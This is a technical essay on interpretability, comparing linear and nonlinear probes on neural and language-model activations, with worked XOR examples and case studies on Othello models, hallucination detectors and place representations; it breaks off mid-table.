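There are 16 combinations, of which 4 are matches. Among the matches, each image appears once in view and once as the target, so their average score is the average of f plus the average of g. The same is true of the 12 mismatches, where each image appears three times in each role. The two groups therefore have the same average score, so no cut-off can put every match above every mismatch. With only two images, this is the XOR problem.

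The researchers found similar amounts of total information about the task in both areas, but a linear readout could extract more information about whether a target was in view from perirhinal cortex than from IT. Task information also arrived earlier in IT, as expected if it flows from IT to perirhinal cortex. Rust describes the signals in IT as "tangled" and those in perirhinal cortex as untangled. The process ends in a group of perirhinal cells, which Rust calls "bingo neurons", that fire whenever the current target is in view, whichever image that is.

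A model of the untangling reproduced the perirhinal responses well by combining IT neurons whose responses were related differently for matches and distractors. In a simplified version, two IT neurons each respond either 1 above or 1 below their average. They deviate in the same direction for matches and in opposite directions for distractors. Neither neuron's average response depends on whether the target is in view. The deviations sum to 2 or −2 for matches and 0 for distractors. A later neuron that adds them and outputs 0 for negative totals responds with 2 or 0 to matches and 0 to every distractor. Its average response is higher for matches, so a linear decoder can use it. This neuron is one unit of the two-unit ReLU solution to XOR, and the other unit responds to negative totals.

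The comparison between areas made the result convincing. In IT, the researchers found information that a linear readout missed, which showed that their methods could detect a nonlinear code. Without that comparison, finding that a linear readout captured most of the information in perirhinal cortex could have reflected a limitation of the methods. Researchers can make a similar comparison between layers of a language model. If an MLP probe beats a linear probe at layer 5 but ties with it at layer 15, using the same examples and training recipe, the tie is more informative than it would be alone.

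The format of the information also depends on the task. Roth and Rust (2018), in *Inferotemporal cortex multiplexes behaviorally-relevant target match signals and visual representations*, note that IT had both a large linear component and a considerable quadratic one in the earlier task. In their own experiment, two monkeys searched for objects that varied in position, size and background. IT contained a linearly separable signal for target matches, and this signal reflected the monkeys' mistakes. So these signals are not always tangled in IT.

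### Why classifiers tie on brain scans

Kragel, Carter and Huettel (2012), in *What Makes a Pattern?*, reviewed 115 fMRI studies that used pattern classifiers. Of these, 110 used linear methods and 16 used nonlinear ones. Only 11 used both, so about nine in ten could not have shown whether the two kinds of method performed equally well.

Misaki, Kim and colleagues ran one of the more systematic comparisons of classifiers on fMRI data in *Comparison of multivariate classifiers and response normalizations for pattern-information fMRI* (2010). They tested six because researchers knew little about how different classifiers performed on such data. Kragel and colleagues cite the paper when warning that overfitting is a serious risk in fMRI, particularly for nonlinear methods.

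Kragel and colleagues also simulated four kinds of signal in a small patch of voxels and tried to decode them with linear and RBF-kernel support vector machines. In three cases, individual voxels differed between the two states, and both classifiers decoded the signal. In the fourth, two groups of voxels switched between positive and negative activity in state A, always with opposite signs, and were inactive in state B. Each voxel's average was the same in both states, and only the nonlinear classifier could distinguish them. Kragel and colleagues describe this as an interaction between voxels. From their description, though, a single voxel would also carry some of the information, still in nonlinear form, because its activity is further from its average in state A.

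Real scans make such a signal much harder to find. *A comparison of fMRI adaptation and multivariate pattern classification analysis* (Sapountzis, Schluppeck and colleagues, 2010) points out that a typical voxel contains many thousands of neurons with varied properties. Suppose a voxel has 10,000 neurons, and each responds more strongly to one of two values of a feature, chosen at random. Most of these preferences cancel out in the voxel's average, leaving a difference that is typically about 1% of a single neuron's, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of neurons.

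Averaging and scanner noise affect nonlinear patterns more than linear ones. Suppose they lower the accuracy with which a classifier can read each of two features from 90% to 60%. If the errors are independent, accuracy on the features' XOR falls from 82% to 52%. A linear classifier trained on either feature is still 10 points above chance, while a nonlinear classifier trained on the XOR is only 2 points above. With 200 test trials, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 3.5 points, so the XOR would be almost undetectable.

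The number of trials limits training as well. In the simulation, Kragel and colleagues gave each classifier only five neighbouring voxels and about 220 training examples. A quadratic function of five voxels has 15 quadratic terms, and 220 examples are enough to estimate them fairly well. A region of 500 voxels has 125,250 such terms, and a person can't stay in a scanner long enough to provide that many trials. Linear and nonlinear classifiers are therefore likely to tie on fMRI data whether the underlying neural code is linear or not. Schulz and colleagues found that linear and nonlinear methods can perform equally well even with data from thousands of people.

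### What carries over to artificial networks

Researchers can record an artificial network's activations completely and without measurement noise. They can also manipulate the network precisely. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that these two advantages make artificial networks good for testing whether neuroscientists' methods work. Voxel averaging therefore can't explain a tie between linear and nonlinear probes on a language model, unless the researchers averaged the activations themselves. Greedy probes or a shortage of labelled examples still can.

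Ivanova and colleagues argue that the right probe depends on the goal of the research. If researchers only want to know whether activations contain some information, they should use the most flexible probe they can, and it doesn't matter whether a linear one does as well. If they want to know how the activations are organised, the form of the probe expresses their hypothesis about that organisation. A simple probe's success is then interesting, because there is no obvious reason for a highly nonlinear network to arrange the information so simply.

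They also recommend encoders for some questions. An encoder predicts the activations from the property, the reverse of what a probe normally does, and measures how much of the variation in the activations the property explains. A linear probe and an MLP probe might both decode a property perfectly even though it explains only a tiny part of that variation, and comparing the two probes would not reveal this.

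The neuroscientists' argument is most relevant to a further goal, finding out whether later parts of the network could easily use the information. Ivanova and colleagues consider a linear probe a reasonable proxy for this in many cases. But they point out that most transformations from one layer to the next are nonlinear, so a linear probe does not faithfully model what the next layer does. They ask researchers who restrict a probe to explain why. Simpler probes might also be more likely to find features that affect the network's behaviour, but Ivanova and colleagues note that nobody had shown this systematically.

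In a transformer, researchers don't have to guess what the reader computes, because they can look it up in the architecture. An older type of MLP block takes the activations h at one token and computes

output = W₂ φ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where φ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. Each hidden unit first computes a weighted sum of the activations and then applies φ. Step 1 of the neuroscientists' argument, which is only roughly true of neurons, is exactly true of these units. The block as a whole, however, has the same form as an MLP probe with one hidden layer. Since two ReLU units are enough for an XOR, the block can compute one and write the result for later layers to use.

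Many current models, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma, use gated units instead. A gated unit computes

φ(w · h) × (v · h)

which is the product of two readings of the activations, one of them passed through φ. In Llama and Qwen, φ(x) is x / (1 + exp(−x)), which has the same sign as x. One gated unit can therefore solve XOR in the same way as a rank-1 quadratic probe, so for these models a linear probe underestimates what even a single hidden unit can read.

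The table lists the parts of a transformer that read the activations and the probe that most resembles each.

| Reader | What it computes | Closest probe |
|---|---|---|
| Output matrix after the last layer | One weighted sum for each possible next token | Linear |
| Ordinary hidden unit | A weighted sum, then a nonlinear function | Linear |
| Gated hidden unit | A product of two weighted sums, one passed through a nonlinear function | Rank-1 quadratic |
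| Whole MLP block | A weighted sum of thousands of hidden units | MLP with one hidden layer |
| Attention head | A weighted average of linear readings from several tokens | Attention probe |

Transformers also rescale the activation vector before each of these steps, usually to a standard length. This can change how a probe with a constant term classifies the vector, though it has no effect if the probe's boundary passes through the origin. Researchers who want to imitate the reader should therefore train their probes on the rescaled activations.

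A linear probe is the natural model of the output matrix and of an ordinary hidden unit, while an MLP with one hidden layer is the natural model of what the next block can compute from the activations at one token. A linear probe is therefore too strict a test of whether the network could use a property in its next block. A tie between the two probes would mean that the block's nonlinearity adds little to its ability to extract that property.

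In most comparisons, the MLP probes are far weaker than the network's own MLP blocks. Kavuri and colleagues used a probe with 128 hidden units, while each MLP block in Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models they tested, has 14,336. The block also learned from trillions of tokens, and the probe from about 450 examples. The network may therefore have learned to use a nonlinear pattern that the probe had no realistic chance of finding. But the block's weights are fixed, so a new probe may also find a direction that none of the block's units respond to. Both linear and MLP probes estimate what a decoder could learn to extract from the activations, without showing what the network itself extracts.

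## High-dimensional codes in which almost any label is linearly readable

A linear probe can reach the best possible score on a property even when the network has no dedicated feature for it. The population gap is then zero, so linear and MLP probes would tie even with unlimited data. This can happen when nonlinear units respond to combinations of several variables. Their responses can spread the inputs over so many dimensions that a linear probe can separate almost any grouping of them, whether or not the network uses that grouping.

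### Two inputs and three nonlinear units

A large number of dimensions does not by itself make a label linearly readable. Lee and Kondor embedded two features in 64 dimensions with a random affine map (a linear map plus a constant), and a linear probe for the XOR of the features stayed at chance. It failed because an affine map keeps the four combinations of feature values in a plane, however many coordinates it adds.

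Nonlinear units can lift the four combinations out of the plane. Let x₁ and x₂ each be −1 or 1, and feed them into three ReLU units with arbitrary weights:

a = ReLU(3x₁ + x₂)

b = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂)

c = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂)

| x₁ | x₂ | a | b | c | −4a + 7b + 5c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

None of the units computes the XOR, but the weighted sum in the last column is 7 when the inputs differ and 5 when they agree. A linear probe on a, b and c is therefore 100% accurate, so an MLP probe cannot do better.

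This works because any function of two such inputs is a constant plus multiples of x₁, x₂ and the product x₁x₂. For a ReLU unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and no constant term, the coefficient of the product is ±½ min(|w₁|, |w₂|). Every unit that responds to both inputs therefore contains some of the product, and a linear probe can isolate it if the units are varied enough. If the weights are drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution, three units are enough 15 times out of 16, and ten units fail about once in 262,000 times.

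The XOR is still much harder to read than the inputs. In the example, the widest gap that a flat boundary can leave between the two classes is 0.21 for the XOR and 2.8 for x₁, so far less noise can hide the XOR. Other features weaken the XOR signal further. In a wide random layer that receives only x₁ and x₂, the product x₁x₂ typically affects a unit about 60% as much as either input does. If each unit also receives 100 other features of similar strength, the figure falls to about 8%.

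### Mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex

In neuroscience, a neuron has mixed selectivity when it responds to several aspects of a task at once. If the effects of those aspects simply add up, the responses stay in a few dimensions, so a high-dimensional code needs nonlinear mixing. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, studied mixed selectivity in recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember two objects in order. The task used four objects, which make 12 ordered pairs, and two kinds of memory test, giving 24 conditions.

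If every neuron added up its responses to the first object, the second object and the type of test, the 24 conditions would span at most 8 dimensions, counting the constant. By Cover's theorem, a linear classifier could then produce no more than about 5% of the 16.8 million possible two-class labellings. With 24 dimensions, it could produce all of them. Rigotti and colleagues found that the neurons' nonlinear mixing made the code high-dimensional, and that the dimensionality collapsed on trials where the monkeys made mistakes.

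A network doesn't have to learn this kind of code. In *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex*, a simulated network with random connections had mixed selectivity in 99.9% of its 1,000 units. But Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014), in *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity*, found that random connections only partly explain the selectivity of real prefrontal neurons, so other factors probably contribute in the brain. It is also unclear how common nonlinear mixing is. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* reports only a limited amount in both areas it compares.

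### Two kinds of code on the same four points

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, propose a way to tell a general direction from a code that merely happens to be separable. They train a linear decoder on some conditions and test it on others. They call this accuracy cross-condition generalisation performance, and call a variable abstract if it is significantly higher than it would be with the conditions at random positions. An ordinary test set contains new examples of the same conditions, so accuracy on it doesn't separate the two cases.

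Suppose there are four conditions, in which x₁ is the context (−1 or 1) and x₂ is whether the trial ends in a reward (1) or not (−1). Let the activations be

h = (x₁, x₂, s·x₁x₂)

where s is the strength of the product. Now train a decoder for context on the two rewarded conditions only. The difference between them is (2, 0, 2s), so the natural weights are (1, 0, s). On the unrewarded conditions, this decoder gives the score

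x₁(1 − s²)

The decoder transfers perfectly if s is below 1, is useless if s equals 1, and is always wrong if s is above 1. The table shows the best linear accuracy when training on all four conditions, then the accuracy of decoders trained on rewarded conditions and tested on unrewarded ones.

| s | Context, all conditions | XOR, all conditions | Context, transfer | XOR, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
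| 0 | 100% | 75% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

With s = 0 the points form a flat square. With s = 1 they are all equally far apart, much like random points in a high-dimensional space. Context is perfectly readable in both codes, and a linear probe and an MLP would tie on it. But only the square has a single context direction that works with or without a reward. The middle row shows that a code can have both abstract directions and a readable XOR. The XOR decoder fails to transfer there because the XOR and context labels are identical on rewarded trials, so the decoder learns context instead.

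Bernardi and colleagues also measure how nearly parallel a variable's directions are across conditions. Their parallelism score is the average cosine of the angles between these directions. For the context variable in this example, the score is (1 − s²)/(1 + s²), which is 1 for the square, 0.6 for the middle code and 0 when s = 1.

They applied these measures to 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas of two monkeys. The monkeys saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct responses to all four images switched without warning. Context, response and reward gave eight conditions, which can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways.

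A linear decoder could read the context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy just after an image appeared, but its accuracy on held-out conditions was at chance. In the anterior cingulate cortex just before the image appeared, ordinary accuracy was also about 90%, but accuracy on held-out conditions was about 80%.

Bernardi and colleagues also report that when the monkeys made errors, cross-condition performance for context and ordinary decoding fell by similar amounts in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (0.069 and 0.063). Only the first drop was significant, mainly because the uncertainty in the second was three times as large.

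Their clearest result for artificial networks comes from a small network they trained to classify images of the digits 1 to 8 as odd or even, and as above 4 or not. A linear decoder could read all 35 ways of splitting the digits into two groups of four from the last hidden layer, with accuracy close to 100%. Only the decoders for the two trained splits generalised significantly to held-out digits. On the other 33 splits, an MLP would have had almost no room to improve on a linear probe, and a researcher could have mistaken any of them for a feature.

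### XORs in language models

Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, found something similar in language models. Marks took true and false statements about the locations of cities, such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela", and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. Each statement then had three binary features: whether it began with Alice, whether it contained "not" and whether it was true. Marks ran the statements through LLaMA-2-13B and trained logistic regression on the layer 14 activations at the final full stop.

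Linear probes could read every XOR that Marks tried with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, including the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains not", which the model has no obvious use for. Training used 80% of the roughly 3,000 statements. A linear probe in 5,120 dimensions could fit almost any labels on those 2,400 examples, but that can't explain such high accuracy on the test statements.

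Other attempts to read XORs linearly were less successful. One commenter used an internal model and 100,000 product reviews to probe for the XOR of "begins with Alice" and positive sentiment. Probes for the separate features were over 90% accurate, but the XOR probe reached at most 75%. A probe can reach 75% without any XOR direction by getting three of the four combinations right. Another commenter found that XOR probes on Pythia-70M exceeded 75% only in the last layer and at one stage of training.

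Lee and Kondor ran a more recent test on small Pythia models. Linear probes were not enough for an XOR task in either early or late layers, and the lowest degree of polynomial probe that worked was 2. They conclude that this minimum degree depends on the task rather than the layer. That can't be true in general, because a network that writes the product of two features to its activations lowers the degree to 1, as LLaMA-2-13B seems to have done for the features that Marks chose.

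A model can also make only a limited number of XORs linearly readable. With n features, there are about 2ⁿ XORs, including combinations of three or more features. A proof in the replies to Marks shows that making them all linearly readable takes at least 2^(n/2) dimensions, so a layer with 5,120 dimensions could do this for at most 24 features. Models may still make most XORs of two features readable, since there are far fewer of those.

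### Why the XORs are there

Marks ran these experiments after Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind argued that models in a different study had made an XOR linearly readable. Shah did not expect this of arbitrary features, but suggested that XORs could be useful. If two features and their XOR are linearly readable, a linear readout can compute any true-or-false function of the two features. An XOR with the presence of "not" might help a model process negation. But usefulness poorly explains the XORs of some other pairs that Marks tested, such as whether a text contains "true" and whether it contains "banana".

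The XORs may instead be a side effect of other computations. One commenter proposed that a model computes each feature slightly differently depending on which others are present. For example, two features carried by the same attention head split its attention, so each is weaker when the other is present. Any such systematic difference adds a product term to the activations, which a linear probe can detect. Another commenter passed artificial features through ten random ReLU blocks and found a readable XOR only when the input contained many copies of each feature. Extra copies make a feature stronger relative to the rest, so this result fits the calculation above, in which unrelated features obscure the product.

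Marks leaned towards a related explanation, that a probe can combine many weak signals from features the model computes for other reasons. To test whether random mixing was enough to make an XOR readable, Marks shuffled the weights of LLaMA-2-13B. Probes could still distinguish "Alice" from "Bob", but their accuracy on the XOR of "Alice" and "not" no longer exceeded 75%. Training therefore seems to have made the XOR readable, although this doesn't show that the model used it.

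*Compressed Computation* (2025) studies a toy network that has to compute the AND of many pairs of features. XORs can also be read from the same hidden units, although the network never had to compute them. In one worked case, the weights needed to read an XOR are about 2.4 times as large overall as those needed to read a single feature, so the usual penalty on squared weights is nearly six times as high. Regularisation will therefore tend to favour a probe that reads the single feature if both fit the training data.

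This helps with a puzzle that Marks raised. A probe for truth trained only on Alice's statements transferred well to Bob's, but it should have been useless there if XORs were as prominent as basic features, as in the table above when s = 1. The XOR of "Alice" and "not" also showed up only from about the sixth principal component onwards, while the basic features appeared in the first and third, which suggests that s is well below 1.

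Transfer from ordinary to negated statements was much worse. An ordinary statement is true exactly when the city is in the named country, so a probe trained on these statements could be reading either "the statement is true" or "the city is in that country". The two have opposite labels on negated statements, because each is the XOR of the other with whether the statement contains "not". Computing both is useful to a model that handles negation, so the two may be similarly strong in its activations.

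### Untrained networks

A random network is a useful baseline because it has no learned features. If a linear probe does as well on it as on the trained network, the architecture and the input explain the score.

*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) made this comparison for a graph transformer that designs molecules. Linear probes could predict physical and chemical properties of 32,054 molecules from its embeddings. They did almost equally well on an untrained copy, so their success isn't evidence that the model learned any chemistry.

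Arithmetic has the same problem. In base 8, the remainder of a number after division by 8 is its last digit, so a probe that predicts this remainder may seem to detect a mathematical concept when it only recovers a digit of the input. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) found that such remainders could be decoded perfectly from the raw digits and from a random encoder, and well above chance from an untrained Pythia-160M. Only properties that combined several digits, such as the leading digit of the answer, distinguished the trained encoder.

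Even the intermediate steps of a calculation may be readable before training. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) looks at transformers that learn to find a given digit of a number N in base B, for which the formula is

⌊N/Bᴰ⌋ mod B

where D is the position of the digit and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Linear probes could read Bᴰ, N/Bᴰ and the rounded quotient from the residual stream, which might suggest that the network follows the formula step by step. But these quantities were already substantially decodable at initialisation, so finding them in the trained network is weak evidence of how it calculates.

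How hard a random baseline is to beat depends on which of its layers are trained. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) tests whether language models learn who did what to whom in a sentence. Its baseline keeps the transformer blocks at their random starting weights but trains the token embeddings and output layer in the same way as the pretrained model's. This baseline is hard to beat because random transformers can solve several algorithmic tasks when only their embedding layers are trained, as *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) found. A fully random network would be easier to beat, but some of the pretrained model's advantage could then come from its trained embeddings.

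Higher probe accuracy on a trained network than on an untrained one doesn't prove that a feature exists either. The XOR of "Alice" and "not" was readable in LLaMA-2-13B but not in the shuffled copy, yet it may still be a by-product of training. Researchers could learn more by training both linear and MLP probes on both networks. If the MLP outperforms the linear probe on the untrained network but only matches it on the trained one, training has probably made existing information easier to read linearly.

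### Testing whether a direction transfers

When linear and nonlinear probes tie on a high-dimensional code, this can be good evidence that no more flexible probe would predict the label better. It doesn't show that the network has a feature for the label, since the same tie can appear for dozens of arbitrary groupings of the inputs. To conclude that it does, researchers should at least check that the linear probe's direction still predicts the label under conditions absent from training.

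Some probing experiments already include such a test. Kavuri and colleagues, for example, tested their misconception probes on topics absent from training. The linear probes' success on those topics is better evidence of directions shared between topics than their tie with the MLP.

In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) gave Llama and Qwen models the monkeys' task. The models saw one of four made-up words, answered "left" or "right", and learned from the reward whether they were correct. Occasionally, all the correct answers switched without warning. In some sessions, a model that got one word wrong after a switch also changed its answers to the other words, which suggests it had inferred the new context.

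Zeng and Wang trained decoders for context on one pair of words and tested them on the other pair. These decoders were 85.0% accurate in sessions with such inference and 75.4% accurate in the other sessions. Ordinary decoding accuracy was also higher in the sessions with inference (86.2% versus 78.8%), so most of the improvement was in how readable the context was overall rather than specifically in how well it transferred between pairs.

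Brain recordings suggest that learning can produce transfer. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, neurons' context preferences in one set of coloured stimuli were initially unrelated to those in another. By the end of training, the two were correlated (r = 0.37), and a context decoder trained on one set worked on the other.

The result of a transfer test depends on which conditions are held out. Marks's truth probe would have passed a test on a new speaker but failed one on negation. Transfer can also come from the input alone. In the shuffled LLaMA-2-13B, "Alice" still has the same embedding at every occurrence, so a probe for the word may well transfer between statements with and without "not", even though the network has learned nothing. Researchers should therefore run the same test on an untrained copy, and count a direction as evidence of a learned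 feature only if it transfers clearly better in the trained network.

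## How the choice of label and data makes the gap appear or vanish

Researchers who ask nearly the same question about similar networks sometimes disagree about whether a nonlinear probe helps, often because they trained their probes on different labels or different examples.

### Black and white discs in Othello

Othello is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. If a move traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million random but legal games, written as lists of moves. The network was never given the board state, but its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

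They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The table shows the probes' error rates on the trained network and on a copy with random weights.

| Layer | Trained, linear | Trained, MLP | Random, linear | Random, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9 | 11.3 | 26.7 | 25.5 |
| 4 | 20.6 | 3.4 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| 7 | 22.2 | 1.7 | 28.7 | 26.2 |

On the trained network, the MLP's lead over the linear probe grew from 10.6 points at layer 1 to 20.5 at layer 7. On the random network, its lead never exceeded 2.5 points. If the MLP were computing the board from the moves by itself, it would probably have done so on the random network too. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represents the board, the representation does not have a simple linear form.

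A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear representation in the same network by changing the label. They labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of by whether it was black or white. Linear probes for the new label reached 99.6% accuracy, slightly more than the 98.7% of the best MLP for colour. Linear probes for colour did not exceed 75.0% at any layer.

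To see why colour is so much harder, let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Then

c = m × t

because a disc is black if it is mine and I am playing black, or if it is my opponent's and I am playing white. Colour is therefore an XOR label, built from whose disc it is and whose turn it is. If the activations carry m and t along separate directions but not their product, a probe trained like logistic regression can only guess the colour.

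The scores fit this explanation well. A linear probe can easily tell whether a square is empty, since a square stays occupied once someone has played there. Over a 60-move game, about 46% of squares are empty on average. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right on 46% + 54%/2 = 73% of squares. The linear probes were right on about 75%, so they had learned almost nothing about colour.

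Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained both kinds of probe on both labels, using the same network and the same positions.

| Label | Linear | MLP | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | 74.5% | 89.2% | 14.7 points |
| Mine, theirs or empty | 98.6% | 98.5% | −0.1 points |

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert either label into the other, yet nonlinear probes do much better than linear ones on colour and only about as well on the other label. Li and colleagues were right that colour is not linearly readable, but this did not show that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

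The 14.7-point gap also understates the population gap, because Garg trained each probe on only about 4,700 positions per square. With more data, Li and colleagues' MLP was up to 98.3% accurate on colour, so the population gap is probably at least 23 points. Garg's MLP fell short of that accuracy, which reduced the measured gap by about 9 points.

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained an Othello network and found almost the same pattern, with linear accuracy of about 75% for colour and up to 99.5% for the relative label. They argue that the relative label is natural for this network because it predicts moves for both players in turn, and finding a legal move only requires knowing which discs belong to the player about to move. Many of the network's attention heads attend to every other move, which picks out one player's moves.

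The network could have made colour linearly readable by writing the product of m and t for each square into its activations, but it didn't do so at any layer. Both parts of an XOR can therefore be linearly readable when the XOR itself is not. By contrast, the XORs that Marks found in LLaMA-2-13B were linearly readable.

Nanda and colleagues also checked that the network uses the relative label. They shifted its activations along the probe's directions to change the owner of a disc, then compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors, versus 2.72 without the shift. Li and colleagues made more complicated edits with their MLP probe and did about as well, with 0.12 errors.

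### Two verdicts on hallucination

Hallucination detectors use a model's activations to predict whether an answer is wrong. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) compared many detectors on three datasets and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models read ready-made answers, some factual and some hallucinated, rather than writing their own, and the probes received the activation at the last token.

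The simplest classifier uses the difference between the two class means, δ, as its weights. Its AUROC was 0.834. Linear discriminant analysis, or LDA, instead uses Σ⁻¹δ, the best weights for two Gaussian classes that share a covariance matrix Σ. But with about 4,000 dimensions, Σ has millions of entries, and a few thousand examples give a poor estimate of them. Inverting the matrix then magnifies the errors. Shrinkage reduces this problem by replacing the estimate S with

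(1 − α)S + αvI

where v is the average variance, I the identity matrix and α a number between 0 and 1. LDA with shrinkage scored 0.920, and logistic regression with a strong penalty on large weights scored 0.952.

Shrinkage LDA closes 73% of the gap between the simplest classifier and logistic regression. Lee and colleagues conclude that the signal's apparent complexity mostly reflects the difficulty of estimating a covariance matrix. They also tested this idea by building twelve more complex alternatives, the best of which reached 0.890, and none beat logistic regression.

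But the three classifiers behind the 73% are all linear, so the differences between them don't show whether there is nonlinear structure. A direct comparison with an MLP is better evidence. The MLP, which had 256 hidden units, scored within 0.002 of logistic regression in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

Lee and colleagues also found that detection fell to chance (0.499) when they removed the direction δ from the activations. This result is weaker than it looks, because logistic regression always falls to chance when the two class means are equal, whatever nonlinear signal remains.

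Their tests on instruction-tuned models show that a badly regularised linear probe can create a gap. Logistic regression scored 0.935 with the default penalty, below an MLP's 0.950, but 0.957 with a penalty 1,000 times as strong.

In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion. They put trivia questions to three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, sampled 32 answers to each question, and marked the answers automatically. They then added the word "True" or "False" to each answer and trained probes to predict whether that word was right.

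| Answer | Appended word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | True | 1 |
| Correct | False | 0 |
| Wrong | True | 0 |
| Wrong | False | 1 |

They designed this label to prevent shortcuts. If correct answers tend to be shorter, for example, a probe for correctness could just measure length. With the new label, every answer is labeled 1 with one word and 0 with the other, so length alone can't predict the label. The next table compares the AUROC of an MLP with that of LDA, the strongest linear probe they tried.

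| Model | Training examples per dimension | LDA | MLP | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 280 | 0.711 | 0.759 | 0.048 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 400 | 0.610 | 0.687 | 0.076 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 600 | 0.632 | 0.732 | 0.100 |

Bhandari and colleagues also tested Lee and colleagues' explanation. LDA trained on only 20,000 examples scored 0.557 for Llama and 0.599 for Qwen. Using all the data raised these scores by 0.054 and 0.033, and shrinkage then added at most 0.010. Errors in the covariance matrix can therefore make a gap look larger when data are scarce, but they don't explain the gaps in the table.

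The two studies differ in several other ways:

| | Lee and colleagues | Bhandari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 7 to 8 billion parameters | 2 to 3 billion parameters |
| Answers | Ready-made | Written by the model |
| Label | Whether the answer is hallucinated | Whether the appended word is right |
| Training examples per dimension | About 0.8 to 4.5 | 280 to 600 |
| MLP minus best linear probe, AUROC | −0.002 to 0.001 | 0.048 to 0.100 |

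The amount of data could explain part of the disagreement. With about one example per dimension, an MLP may be unable to learn even a simple product of two features, so the tie that Lee and colleagues found doesn't rule out nonlinear structure. But their linear probes already scored about 0.95, so a nonlinear probe could gain at most about 0.05. The second study's advantage in data is also smaller than it looks in the table, because all of its examples come from 20,000 questions, which is only 7 to 10 questions per dimension.

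The label is a more likely cause of the gap because it is an XOR, like disc colour in Othello. It combines whether the answer is correct with whether the appended word is "False". Suppose a model stores these two facts along separate directions and never combines them. Logistic regression or LDA would then score at chance, while an MLP could compute the XOR itself. The linear probes scored well above chance, so the models do compute something about whether the word fits the answer. But the MLP may have gained its extra 0.05 to 0.10 by computing the rest of the XOR, a possibility Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion. The gap therefore doesn't show that the models encode correctness nonlinearly.

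An MLP that can compute the XOR can also use the shortcuts this design is meant to block. Suppose a probe could guess correctness from length with 60% accuracy. An MLP could reverse that guess whenever the appended word is "False" and predict the new label with the same 60% accuracy. A linear probe can't do this unless the model has already combined length with the appended word. The comparison is therefore uneven, because the design blocks shortcuts better for linear probes than for MLPs.

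Researchers could test whether the XOR causes the gap by training one linear probe on the examples that end in "True" and another on those that end in "False". Within each group, the label is just correctness or its opposite. If these two linear probes together did as well as the MLP, the gap would come from the way the label was built.

The gap also changes with the test data. Bhandari and colleagues trained all their probes on TriviaQA and tested them on two other datasets. The MLP did best in five of six cases. The exception was Qwen on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure subjects, where the MLP scored 0.573 and all three linear probes did better. The difference between class means scored 0.672, up from only 0.541 in validation on TriviaQA.

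Part of the reason may be that the models often asked for clarification on PopQA, which the automatic marking counted as a wrong answer. Qwen did this in 15.6% of its responses, compared with 1.2% in the training data. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama did it more often (21.7%) and its MLP probe still beat the best linear probe by 0.016.

The linear result of Lee and colleagues also does not carry over to answers that a model writes itself. In a small pilot with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe scored 0.943 on ready-made answers. The mean-shift direction computed from those answers scored 0.477 on the model's own answers to questions from the same dataset. It was also almost perpendicular to the mean-shift direction computed from the model's own answers.

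A tie between linear and nonlinear probes is therefore specific to the combination of label, dataset and layer. Neither study supports a conclusion as broad as "hallucination is linear", because collecting or labelling the answers differently can change both which probe does better and by how much.

### Where a place is

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained probes on three sizes of Llama-2 to predict a place's latitude and longitude from the activation at the last token of its name. The linear probe was ridge regression, and the nonlinear probe was an MLP with 256 hidden units. The table shows R² on test data, with the linear probe first and the MLP second.

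| Places | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.881 / 0.897 | 0.896 / 0.916 | 0.911 / 0.926 |
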